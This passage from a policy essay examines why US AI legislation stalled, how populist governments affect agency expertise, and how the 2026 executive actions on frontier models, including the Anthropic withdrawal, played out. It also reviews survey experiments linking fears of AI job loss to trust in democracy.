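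The table helps explain why observers expect such different laws. Hashim predicts a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, because he thinks four Republicans could be won over and Trump might sign it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, stresses the veto and sees an opening for light regulation. In the model's terms, Hashim expects the fourth most willing Republican senator to set the limit, while Londono expects Trump or the eleventh to set it. The administration's recent preference for light rules supports Londono's assumption, although the scale of the defeat could change Republican calculations.

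Democrats also have to agree among themselves. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) reports that the party's progressive wing, including Senator Bernie Sanders, wants to curb superintelligence and pause new data centres. Scott Peters, a moderate who co-sponsored the June draft, called the discussion so far populist and "pretty devoid of fact". Meeting any demand to keep one wing's support may lose Republican votes.

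The contest for Senate leader has made AI law a higher priority. In a letter published on November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper told the two contenders, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He proposed a select committee on AI and asked them to consider banning AI systems that improve themselves without human control. Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations, developer liability and a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

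Hickenlooper also wrote that his committee would help establish Democrats as the party Americans trust. That is an ordinary thing to tell colleagues, but it gives Republicans little reason to take part. Two Democrats and one Republican are starting a House caucus on AI safety, which avoids this problem by sharing the credit, though a caucus has no power to advance a bill.

Control of the Senate has not been enough to pass a broad AI law in the past. As majority leader in 2023, Schumer sought a bipartisan AI law and did much of the work in private, but no broad law followed. Hickok and Rotenberg call the secrecy a consequential mistake. But Republicans controlled the House at the time, so open hearings might not have produced a law either.

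### Records that would separate the explanations

The public record of 2025 and 2026 contains many statements about AI bills but few votes on them. Different records would support each explanation of why the bills failed.

| Explanation | Record that would support it |
|---|---|
| Polarization | A bill wins a majority but falls short of 60 votes or of an override, with the parties on opposite sides |
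| Disputes within a party | Leaders withhold a vote on a bill that most members have publicly backed |
| Lobbying and campaign money | Members who receive industry money turn against a bill more often than colleagues with the same party, similar districts and similar past votes |
| Technical uncertainty | Opponents drop their objections once tests and thresholds exist |
| Competition with China | Opponents accept the same rules once China adopts comparable ones |
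| Crowded calendar | The same bill passes soon after Congress has time for it, with few members changing their positions |

A House *discharge petition* could supply some of this evidence. If 218 members sign one, they can force a vote on a bill that the leadership has held back, and their names are public. Had 218 members signed one for the FRONTIER Act, it would have shown that the Speaker, rather than a lack of support, was holding the bill back.

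Companies often give money to legislators who already agree with them, so a correlation between donations and votes would be weak evidence that the money changed any votes. To show influence, researchers would need to find that members changed position after receiving donations, or that they used a lobbyist's wording in a bill before similar members who had received nothing did.

If the FRONTIER Act has not become law by January, it will expire with the old Congress, and members of the new one would have to reintroduce it. If it then passed within months, that would be evidence that technical uncertainty was not the main obstacle, since few technical disputes will have been settled by then. It would not be a clean test, because party control, the calendar and members' fear of voters will all have changed at once. A failed vote would be more informative, because it would show which members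 withheld the votes the bill needed.

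## Populist governments, agency expertise and executive control of AI

A president can change how the government oversees AI without waiting for Congress, by revoking a predecessor's orders, replacing officials or using powers that existing laws grant. Earlier shocks could therefore have weakened AI oversight even if they had no effect on lawmaking. Job losses and banking crises have raised support for populists, who may push out experts, weaken independent bodies and rule by decree once in office.

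*A Costly Commitment* (Bellodi, Morelli and Vannoni, 2023) offers a theory of why populists replace government officials. Voters who trust politicians let them adjust policy as circumstances change, and candidates compete on competence. When economic or cultural shocks destroy that trust, voters prefer simple promises they can check, such as a border wall or a guaranteed income. A populist makes such promises and then tries to keep them regardless of the consequences. If officials object that a promise is unaffordable, the populist replaces them with people who will carry it out. The paper tests only the part of the theory about what populists do in office.

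### Populist mayors in Italy

Towns that elect populists may have had bad finances or weak staff already. To deal with this objection, Bellodi and colleagues compared Italian towns where a populist candidate for mayor narrowly won with towns where one narrowly lost. This is a *regression discontinuity* design:

effect = average outcome where the populist just won − average outcome where the populist just lost

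Luck can easily decide a race that ends 50.5% to 49.5%, so the two groups of towns should be alike on average before the election. The researchers checked 18 characteristics and found the towns closely matched in population, geography and past politics.

The study used 7,897 contests between 1998 and 2020 in which a populist ran against at least one other candidate. Populists won 27% of them. A candidate counted as populist if they were supported by a party on an academic list of populist parties, such as the League or the Five Star Movement. The estimates use races with margins of up to 6 to 13 points, depending on the outcome being measured, and give the closest races the most weight.

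| Outcome in a typical year of the mayor's term | Average | Effect of electing a populist | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contracts that cost more than agreed | 9% | +5.3 points | +1.3 to +10.8 |
| Debts paid off per euro of new debt | €1.03 | −€0.05 | −€0.08 to −€0.02 |
| Turnover among top managers | 0.23 | +0.13 | +0.09 to +0.20 |
| Top managers with a university degree | 44% | −13.1 points | −19.3 to −9.3 |

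Turnover is the number of managers who join or leave during the year, divided by the number employed. In a town with four top managers, the effect amounts to about one extra arrival or departure every two years. Only 15% of Italian municipalities have managers of this rank, so the findings about expertise come from a minority of towns. The effects were much smaller for ordinary employees, whom a mayor cannot easily remove.

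Bellodi and colleagues found almost no increase in voluntary departures and some increase in forced ones, which suggests that new mayors forced managers out, rather than that managers left because they disliked the mayor. But the evidence for forced removal is incomplete, because the largest increase was in departures that towns recorded under "other reasons", a category that covers about 38% of all departures in the data.

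The populist winners were 12 percentage points less likely to be incumbents, so the effects could partly reflect new mayors wanting new staff. But the effects remained when the researchers dropped incumbents, and also when they dropped newcomers backed by a party that had supported the previous mayor. The researchers also looked for jumps at false thresholds, where there should be none, for example between populists who won by slightly more and slightly less than ten points. They found a jump in about 17% of these tests, even after adjusting for the number of tests, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the ranges in the table.

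Populism is also hard to separate from right-wing politics here, because the Five Star Movement is the only party on the list that is not on the right. The results held when the researchers reclassified the right-wing parties as non-populist one at a time, but they acknowledge that this does not fully separate the two.

Bellodi and colleagues expect similar effects wherever the executive is strong and officials have real discretion. They cite a comparison of two populist mayors. The mayor of Padua had wide powers and imposed restrictive policies on immigrants, while the mayor of Wels in Austria had little influence. An American president has wide powers over federal agencies, so the findings are relevant to AI oversight. But a degree is a crude measure of expertise, and managing a town's contracts is very different from testing an AI model.

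### National leaders since 1900

In *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023) searched 770 books, chapters and articles for descriptions of 1,482 presidents and prime ministers in 60 countries, and classed 51 of these leaders as populist. The populists spent an average of eight years in power over their careers, twice as long as other leaders.

The objection that populists win where things are already going wrong is stronger here, because the same study confirms that they do. A banking crisis raised the chance of a new government being populist by more than 40 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation slowdown in growth raised it by only 2 points.

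Funke and colleagues therefore built a statistical double for each country, using a *synthetic control*. A computer chooses a weighted average of countries that never had a populist leader, so that the average follows the same path as the real country over the 15 years before the populist took office. In an invented example, Turkey's double might be 50% Malaysia, 30% Portugal and 20% Uruguay. Then:

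effect = the country's actual path under the populist − the path of its double

Fifteen years after a populist took office, income per person was about 10% lower than in the country's double. The gap opened after two or three years. Funke and colleagues made the same comparison using indexes of judicial independence, fair elections and press freedom. After ten years, countries with populist leaders scored 5 to 15 points lower than their doubles, a gap they liken to the difference between Norway and Colombia. Only eight of the 51 leaders became full dictators, so most of the decline took place in countries that kept some democratic institutions.

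About 38% of both the populist-led countries and their doubles had suffered a banking crisis in the five years before the populist took office, compared with 20% of all the comparison countries. Institutions in the two groups had also followed similar paths. When the researchers pretended that each populist had arrived five years early, income did not fall behind their doubles' until the real date. These checks make it unlikely that an existing decline explains the whole result, but they cannot rule out a new problem that arose around the time of the election and both helped the populist win and harmed the country afterwards.

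The results for growth also depend on the period. *A Comment on "Populist Leaders and the Economy"* (Chuang, Holian and colleagues, 2024) reproduced a simpler comparison from the study, in which growth was about one percentage point a year lower in the five years after a populist took power. When the years from 1915 to 1945 were added, the gap shrank to 0.43 points and was no longer statistically significant. The comment did not re-examine the results for institutions, which matter more for AI.

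The national study offers only indirect evidence about regulators' expertise, because courts and a free press can expose bad regulation but are not technical agencies. Funke and colleagues class Donald Trump's first presidency as populist, but their main estimates use leaders who took office between 1946 and 2004, and his second presidency falls outside their data.

### American AI agencies since January 2025

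Joe Biden's main order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, January 20, 2025, as Mondaq (2026) and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) note. He could do so without Congress because gridlock had kept it from putting the requirement into law.

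The agency that tested AI models kept operating under a new name. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (June 3, 2025), Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to CIO Dive. CAISI stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main government contact for testing.

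This may have been mostly a change of name, and MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* calls it a continuation of the institute's core mission, but the priorities also changed. The five focus areas that NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists for CAISI include secure deployment, spreading the use of American AI, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries, but not preventing harm to the public. In June 2026, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to have CAISI resume publishing its evaluations of the most advanced models, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Without published evaluations, outsiders cannot judge how good the agency's work is.

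CAISI's budget is small but may grow. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the congressional agreement for 2026 provided up to $10 million for CAISI out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI research. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) lists CAISI's funding as $11 million and the 2027 request as $28 million, while funding for NIST's laboratories would fall from $844 million to $729 million. FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's top science official, told Congress that CAISI could benefit from more resources.

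The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants Congress to increase this funding, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year for the tasks assigned to it in the administration's AI plan. Even the larger budget the administration has requested would cover only a third of that estimate. Still, the administration would be unlikely to ask to more than double the agency's funding if it were set on dismantling its AI expertise.

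Budgets are only a rough guide to expertise, and these figures do not show how many specialists CAISI employs. To test whether the Italian pattern applies, researchers would need to know how many technical staff left after January 2025, whether officials forced them out and what qualifications their replacements had.

### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, Trump partly reversed his hands-off approach by signing the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order covers models with advanced cybersecurity abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified testing process. It expressly does not authorize a licensing requirement.

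The order gives NIST only a consulting role and does not mention CAISI. Expertise may therefore have moved to the security agencies instead of disappearing. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but the order covers only cyber abilities and not other dangers, such as an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon. Classified tests are also harder for outside researchers to check.

Industry seems to have influenced the final text of the executive order. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (PBS News, 2026) reports that he had worried about weakening America's technological lead.

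The theory of populist promises only partly explains Trump's AI policy. It predicts that a populist will keep a promise whatever the circumstances, and Trump had promised to free AI companies from regulation. He changed course after AI models became much better at hacking, although he formally kept his promise by making the system voluntary.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the department relied on national security export controls and that the ban extended to foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts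 Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic thought the directive might be a "misunderstanding" about security flaws in Fable 5, according to DefenseMirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). On June 30, the company announced that the department had lifted the controls and said it would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

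OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organizations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the administration pressured OpenAI to do this, and that OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default".

### Weak oversight or fast oversight

Critics say these events show that the government has no policy. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes "case-by-case interventions without clear rules" that left companies uncertain. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary form of licensing, imposed after the fact. It also suggests that officials may have been punishing Anthropic, which had insisted on limits to the military use of its models.

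The restrictions on OpenAI weaken the suspicion that the government had singled out Anthropic. Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that they answered the question. Some doubt remains, because OpenAI agreed to a limited release in advance, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw products that customers were already using.

Others see the beginnings of a working system. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) calls the June order the administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance so far. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests it could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. The government also got results quickly. Anthropic disabled its most advanced models on the day of the directive, while Congress was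 still debating AI bills.

The government could act this quickly without a new statute because export controls rest on laws that Congress passed long before these models existed. However, older powers may be poorly suited to a new problem. A ban on foreign users does not stop a dangerous American user, and Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic cut off everyone. A company that could reliably check nationality might have kept selling to Americans.

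Mandatory licensing would be on weaker legal ground. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits for new models without existing statutory authority or a new law, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But pressure can partly replace a legal requirement, because developers who saw what happened to Anthropic have good reason to take part in a "voluntary" review. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) therefore describes the order as, in practice, an involuntary approval system.

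The two readings concern different parts of governing capacity. In June 2026 the government was very good at getting a large company to comply but much worse at making rules that companies could follow in advance. It reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). A developer that does not know the standard cannot design its tests to meet it, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat rival companies alike.

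The critics therefore describe the oversight system as a whole more accurately, even though the government showed real power. It is harder to judge whether the government used that power well in Anthropic's case, because that depends on how serious the flaws in Fable 5 were and what changed in the 18 days before officials lifted the controls. If the flaws were dangerous and Anthropic fixed them, the intervention may have prevented harm despite the poor procedure.

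### How much earlier shocks explain

The 2024 election result explains fairly well why Trump revoked Biden's order. If Trump had lost, Kamala Harris, who was vice-president when Biden issued the order, would probably have kept it. But a conventional, non-populist Republican who opposed regulation might also have revoked it, since new presidents often cancel orders from the other party.

The election result is much harder to attribute to the earlier shocks. The calculation that a smaller trade shock would have cost Trump the presidency applies to 2016, not 2024. The 2008 crisis was more than 16 years old when he returned to office, and the far right's gains after past banking crises had usually faded within about eight years. The shocks could still have mattered indirectly, by helping him win in 2016 and reshape his party, but neither the Italian study nor the national one estimates such an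 effect.

The events of June 2026 are even harder to trace to earlier shocks, because the models' new hacking abilities were a more immediate cause. A president with no populist leanings might also have restricted a model that officials thought was dangerous. That president might have followed a more predictable procedure but, with the same gridlock in Congress, would also have had to rely on executive orders and old laws.

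## Whether AI job losses would add to earlier damage

If AI put many people out of work, it might lower trust and sharpen division much as factory closures did, and so weaken the governments that have to oversee it. AI layoffs cannot have done much of this yet. In January 2026, Armin Granulo of LMU Munich still described AI's impact on the labour market as limited (*Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*, LMU, 2026). Most research therefore studies what effects people expect AI to have on jobs, and how hearing about those effects changes their attitudes.

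### Fear of replacement and trust in democracy

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI replaces jobs rather than creating them were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for political views, attitudes to technology and personal characteristics. However, general pessimism might still explain it, since pessimistic people might be more likely both to expect job losses from AI and to be dissatisfied with democracy.

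The pessimism was also mild. According to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*, the average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3. The survey dates from 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release.

To test for causation, the researchers ran experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Each participant saw a future in which AI either eliminates more jobs than it creates or creates more than it eliminates. Those who saw the job losses reported "greater erosion of trust in democracy" and were less willing to take part in the politics of how AI develops. In a preprint with the same title, the researchers had found the same pattern among 400 Americans.

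ScienceBlog calls the effect on trust "very large", which is a reason for caution because real events seldom change trust so much. Six weeks without Facebook barely changed people's political attitudes, and even the rise in Spanish unemployment after 2008 would imply a fall in trust in parliament of only about 5 to 12 points out of 100. People who report an erosion of trust after imagining mass job losses may be predicting how society would react, and their own trust in parliament may not have changed.

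The experiments also compare a bad-news scenario with a good-news one. Suppose people who see neither scenario would give democracy 50 points out of 100. If the bad news lowers the score to 45 and the good news raises it to 55, the gap is 10 points, twice the effect of the bad news. If the scores are 50 and 60, the gap is the same but the bad news had no effect. Only a third group that saw neither scenario could distinguish these cases.

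Granulo and his co-authors say that people's beliefs about AI are not fixed and that targeted communication could change them (University of Vienna, *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*). If so, a later message could undo the effect of an earlier one. The experiments give good evidence that how people picture AI's future affects what they say about democracy, but only weak evidence that worry about AI has already caused lasting distrust.

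### What political messages about AI change

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, while another group saw no message. The optimistic politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers.

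Among the 3,304 people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. About 45% were willing to sign one of three Change.org petitions whose texts matched the three statements. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points. The asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
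|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8* |

The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States. In Germany the increase was 2.7 points, which could be due to chance.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces political mobilization and narrows division. The claim about mobilization is too broad, because the pessimistic statement did not make people less willing to sign a petition, and a politician hoping to exploit a backlash would choose that statement. The evidence for narrower division is stronger. The statements mostly changed the minds of people who had disagreed with them. After reading the optimistic or balanced statement, people who still wanted to sign a petition were more likely to choose the balanced one. Division here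 means the split between the optimistic and pessimistic petitions, so the finding is about disagreement over policy, not dislike of the other party's supporters.

However, the statements increased polarization among people whose occupations were highly exposed to AI, as well as among people over 65, those already hostile to technology, and those outside work, education and training. The researchers examined many subgroups, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But if politicians' statements about AI do polarize people in exposed occupations, the average response, which was calm in 2024, could become more polarized as more people come to feel exposed.

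None of the effects on policy preferences lasted. In a follow-up survey of 2,991 of the same people about two months later, those who had read a statement wanted no more or less intervention than those who had not. A campaign repeats its messages for months, so its effects might last longer, but this follow-up is another reason not to conclude that a single exposure causes a lasting loss of trust.

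The two studies had opposite results on political engagement. Granulo and his co-authors found that people who saw job losses were less willing to engage than people who saw job gains. In the petition study, those who read the pessimistic statement were nearly four points more willing to sign than those who read the optimistic one. The politician in the pessimistic statement had promised to act, which may explain the difference. People might withdraw when they hear only about a threat and take part when someone offers a response, but neither study tested this.

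#### Distant dates and familiar tasks

Telling people that AI will arrive soon seems to have little effect on the policies they support. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. They told one group that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, another that it would arrive in 2030, and a third that it would arrive in 2060. The fourth group received no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the three messages taken together increased concern about unemployment, but not support for a basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

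Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests that people found it more believable than a warning of imminent disruption. If so, the finding may no longer hold, because a prediction that sounded far-fetched in early 2024 may sound less so after two more years of rapid progress in AI.

In a 2025 experiment, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Aina Gallego and Piero Stanig showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for policies that restrict the technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for traditional redistribution. Workers who see AI do their job may therefore care more about slowing it down than about larger benefits for those it displaces.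 If using AI at work has the same effect as the videos, it could change opinion more than any forecast has.

### After the 2026 campaign

Battiston and colleagues began by observing that party leaders hardly mentioned AI. By autumn 2026, US candidates and political action committees on both sides were spending heavily on the issue. The campaign is therefore a rough test of whether politicizing AI still reduces mobilization and division.

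Voters still pushed back against data centres in November, when opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Yet Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. In the exit poll, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap, since a person can call an issue a major factor without choosing it over prices or immigration as the main one. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives the backlash a larger role, saying it helped to shape key races.

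Later evidence gives more support to the finding on division, at least locally. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at a Newsweek event that Democratic and Republican voters differed little in the areas that passed restrictions on data centres. Before the election, PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* (2026) described opposition to them as a rare issue uniting voters, and Mathis (2026), in *Will data center backlash decide the midterms?*, found that it did not follow party lines. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. However, national polls show a wide party gap over whether government should limit construction, so agreement about local data centres may not extend to a federal rule.

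Votes on data centres are an imperfect guide to how people would react to job losses. Residents complained about electricity bills, water use and the local environment. Battiston and colleagues think parties avoided AI partly because nobody knew who would win and lose from it, but people who live beside a proposed data centre are much surer how it would affect them. If layoffs made the losers from AI equally easy to identify, politicians would have more reason to organize them, and the moderate opinions of 2024 might not last.

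### Whether the damage would feed on itself

The results of Granulo and his co-authors suggest a possible feedback loop. Fear of losing work lowers trust, lower trust weakens oversight of AI, and weaker oversight allows more job losses and therefore more fear. The importance of such a loop depends on how much of the original damage returns after one full turn. If that share is *g*, then:

total damage = initial damage × (1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + …) = initial damage ÷ (1 − *g*)

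The second form holds as long as *g* is between −1 and 1. If each of the three links has a strength of 0.3, *g* is 0.027, and the loop adds less than 3% to the damage. To double the damage, *g* would have to be 0.5, which requires links of about 0.8 each. These values are illustrative, but they show that a loop can exist and add very little to the damage.

The last link seems especially weak. The main AI safety bills in Congress in 2026 dealt with audits, incident reports and catastrophic accidents, so failing to pass them would not by itself cause many job losses. Even a government that everyone trusted might not know how to prevent AI layoffs. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, told the Newsweek audience that policymakers did not yet have a robust set of answers. He mentioned rules on AI-related layoffs but acknowledged that it would be hard to enforce them or to tell when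 automation had caused a job loss.

Fear of job losses could also lead to stricter rules, in which case *g* is negative and each turn of the loop reduces the damage. Pessimistic messages increased demand for intervention, and Buchanan's respondents wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies. The sign of *g* depends on whether frightened voters still expect politicians to act, and the two sets of experiments gave conflicting results on that.

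AI could weaken its regulators even if public trust doesn't change. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* argues that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and given technology firms a stronger interest in *regulatory capture*, in which an industry controls the officials who are supposed to supervise it. Regulatory capture does not require mass unemployment or an earlier shock.

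### Who would lose work

Chinese imports mostly hurt factory workers in towns whose products competed with those imports. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* that AI threatens a broader group, including people in cognitive occupations with higher incomes and skills. Such jobs are common in cities that the import surge largely spared. Worry about losing jobs to AI is similarly widespread. Mamo heard it from young union members in Michigan, and Persily heard it from skilled programmers at Stanford.

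Comparing the two groups precisely is difficult, because researchers measure exposure to AI differently. The trade studies used actual imports. A common measure for AI, which Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) describes, scores each task in an occupation by what a language model could do:

- 1 if the model alone could double the speed of the task
- 0.5 if it would need additional software to do so
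- 0 otherwise

If an office job has ten equally important tasks, of which four score 1, two score 0.5 and four score 0, its average score is 0.5. That average describes possible time savings, which the employer might use to cut staff or take on more work. Actual use can also lag well behind what is possible. Authorizing prescription refills has the highest possible score, but Anthropic had not observed its model Claude doing it. Legal limits, software requirements and the need for human checks can slow adoption. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* finds that forecasts of which occupations are vulnerable differ widely, so any map of future AI job losses is provisional.

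The people who most expect harm from AI may not be those it threatens most. Borwein and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 and grouped them by how they thought AI would affect companies, consumers and workers. The largest group, 37.5%, expected AI to replace workers' skills, reduce wages and hiring, and give consumers worse goods at higher prices. This group was more likely than others to be white, middle-aged and rural. Another 33.5%, who were more likely to be young, urban and university-educated, thought AI would make workers better at their jobs. The rest expected little change or did not know.

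The pessimists therefore resemble the voters whom earlier shocks moved to the right, although many graduates are also exposed to AI. In the United States, they were more likely than the optimists to have voted for Trump in 2020. They were also keener to reduce immigration, especially of low-skilled workers, but that would do little to stop language models from replacing people. Borwein and colleagues note that populist parties responded to earlier waves of automation by blaming trade, offshoring and migration. If parties shift blame for AI job losses in the same way, old conflicts over trade and migration could become part of the politics of AI.

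These party differences cast doubt on the idea that AI had not yet become a partisan matter, but they may not be stable. Democrats once included more of the optimists, but by autumn 2026 they were more likely than Republicans to want stricter AI regulation, though wanting regulation is different from expecting job losses.

A person's own risk also doesn't determine what they think AI will do to society. *What is Work For?* (2026) finds that in India, people who actively use AI at work see a greater threat to their own jobs (by 0.28 standard deviations) but a smaller threat to society (by 0.17). In the petition study, messages about AI changed demand for intervention without changing how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. The trade studies also found that public employees in exposed regions changed their votes about as much as factory workers did. AI could therefore affect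 people's politics even if it doesn't affect their jobs.

If AI mainly displaced graduates, it would spread the damage to new groups more than deepen it in groups already harmed. That might be worse for governing capacity, because graduates have more trust to lose. Across the OECD, people with a post-secondary degree trust their national government more than people who did not finish upper secondary school. However, Borwein and colleagues observe that educated workers often hold more culturally liberal views than manual workers, and may be less persuaded by the appeals politicians used in earlier periods of automation. Graduates who lost their jobs might turn to parties that want a larger welfare state, or demand stronger AI rules from the institutions they already trust.

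### Whether later shocks hit harder

Suppose two shocks would each lower trust in government by 5 points if they came alone. If their effects simply add up, a region that suffers both loses 10 points. The effects compound, in the strict sense, only if the first shock makes the second more damaging. This could happen if the first leaves people with fewer savings and less patience, and the total loss might then be 14 points. But the total might also be only 7, because people who have already stopped trusting the government have less trust left to lose.

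To detect it, researchers need an *interaction*, which lets the effect of one pressure depend on another. Baccini and Sattler (2024), in *Austerity, economic vulnerability, and populism*, estimated one for elections in Western Europe since the early 1990s. In outline:

effect of austerity on the populist vote = *a* + *d* × (region's economic vulnerability)

Baccini and Sattler found that austerity increased support for populist parties, especially on the radical right, in vulnerable regions and had little effect in others. They counted a region as vulnerable if many of its workers were low-skilled, worked in manufacturing or had routine jobs, since trade and automation threaten such workers most. Data on individual voters showed the same pattern as the regional data.

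The result held when the researchers allowed each region to follow its own trend and when they checked for changes in voting before the cuts. It also did not depend on economic crises, because European governments cut spending in ordinary times too. A strong reaction among vulnerable voters can disappear in the national average, which helps to explain why studies of whole electorates have sometimes found no political damage from austerity.

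Baccini and Sattler's study is still indirect evidence about successive shocks. They measured how vulnerable workers were, not whether those workers had already lost jobs to imports or robots, and they studied votes, not trust. They also acknowledge that comparing many countries and episodes requires stronger assumptions than studying one set of cuts in one country.

The effect of Chinese imports on Congress appeared only after the financial crisis, and the effect of lost factory work on UKIP's vote appeared only after the welfare cuts. Both fit the same pattern, but each is a single sequence of events, and a slow reaction to the first shock alone would produce the same delay.

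A direct test would compare places with similar AI adoption by employers but different past exposure to Chinese imports. If trust in courts and agencies then fell further in the places that imports had hit, that would be evidence of compounding. So far, the connection between the shocks is easier to find in political speech. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) quotes a Pennsylvania campaign advertisement against data centres, in which the Democratic candidate Paige Cognetti said that big companies had come before, "taken what they wanted and left us with their mess". The advertisement shows that a politician thought old grievances would help her case, but not whether they made voters react more strongly.

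The effect on trust would depend on how many jobs were lost. The essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. If unemployment in a country rose from 5% to 15%, and the estimates from Europe after 2008 applied, trust in parliament would fall by about 3 to 7 points out of 100. Those estimates may not apply, because unemployment in Europe came with a banking crash and a long recession, whereas AI could put people out of work while the economy grows.

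Growth would give governments more to share out only if they could tax it. Graduates pay a lot of income tax, and if AI replaced many of them while the profits went to firms that are hard to tax, revenue could fall just as more people needed help. If governments then cut benefits, the cuts would most hurt people who depend on public support, many of whom live in places that have already lost their factories. AI could therefore add to the damage from earlier shocks even if it displaced few of the workers who had suffered them.

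## Crises and distrust that led to stronger regulation

A shock can also leave a government stronger. Congress created deposit insurance, the securities regulator and the consumer finance agency in response to financial crises. It created the consumer finance agency in 2010, when trust in the federal government was close to its lowest on record. According to a rival account, then, social shocks make new rules possible, and the distrust that follows keeps people watching those in power. If this is right, the 2008 crisis and social media may have prepared democracies for AI in some ways while damaging them in others.

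### How a disaster becomes a law

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a recognized problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood usually develop separately, and that a law becomes likely when all three are present at once. Kingdon called this an open *policy window* and found that such windows close quickly. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studied *focusing events*, which can open these windows. They are sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and officials learn of them at about the same time as the public, so they have little chance to play them down. The American banking reforms of 1933 show the process in four steps.

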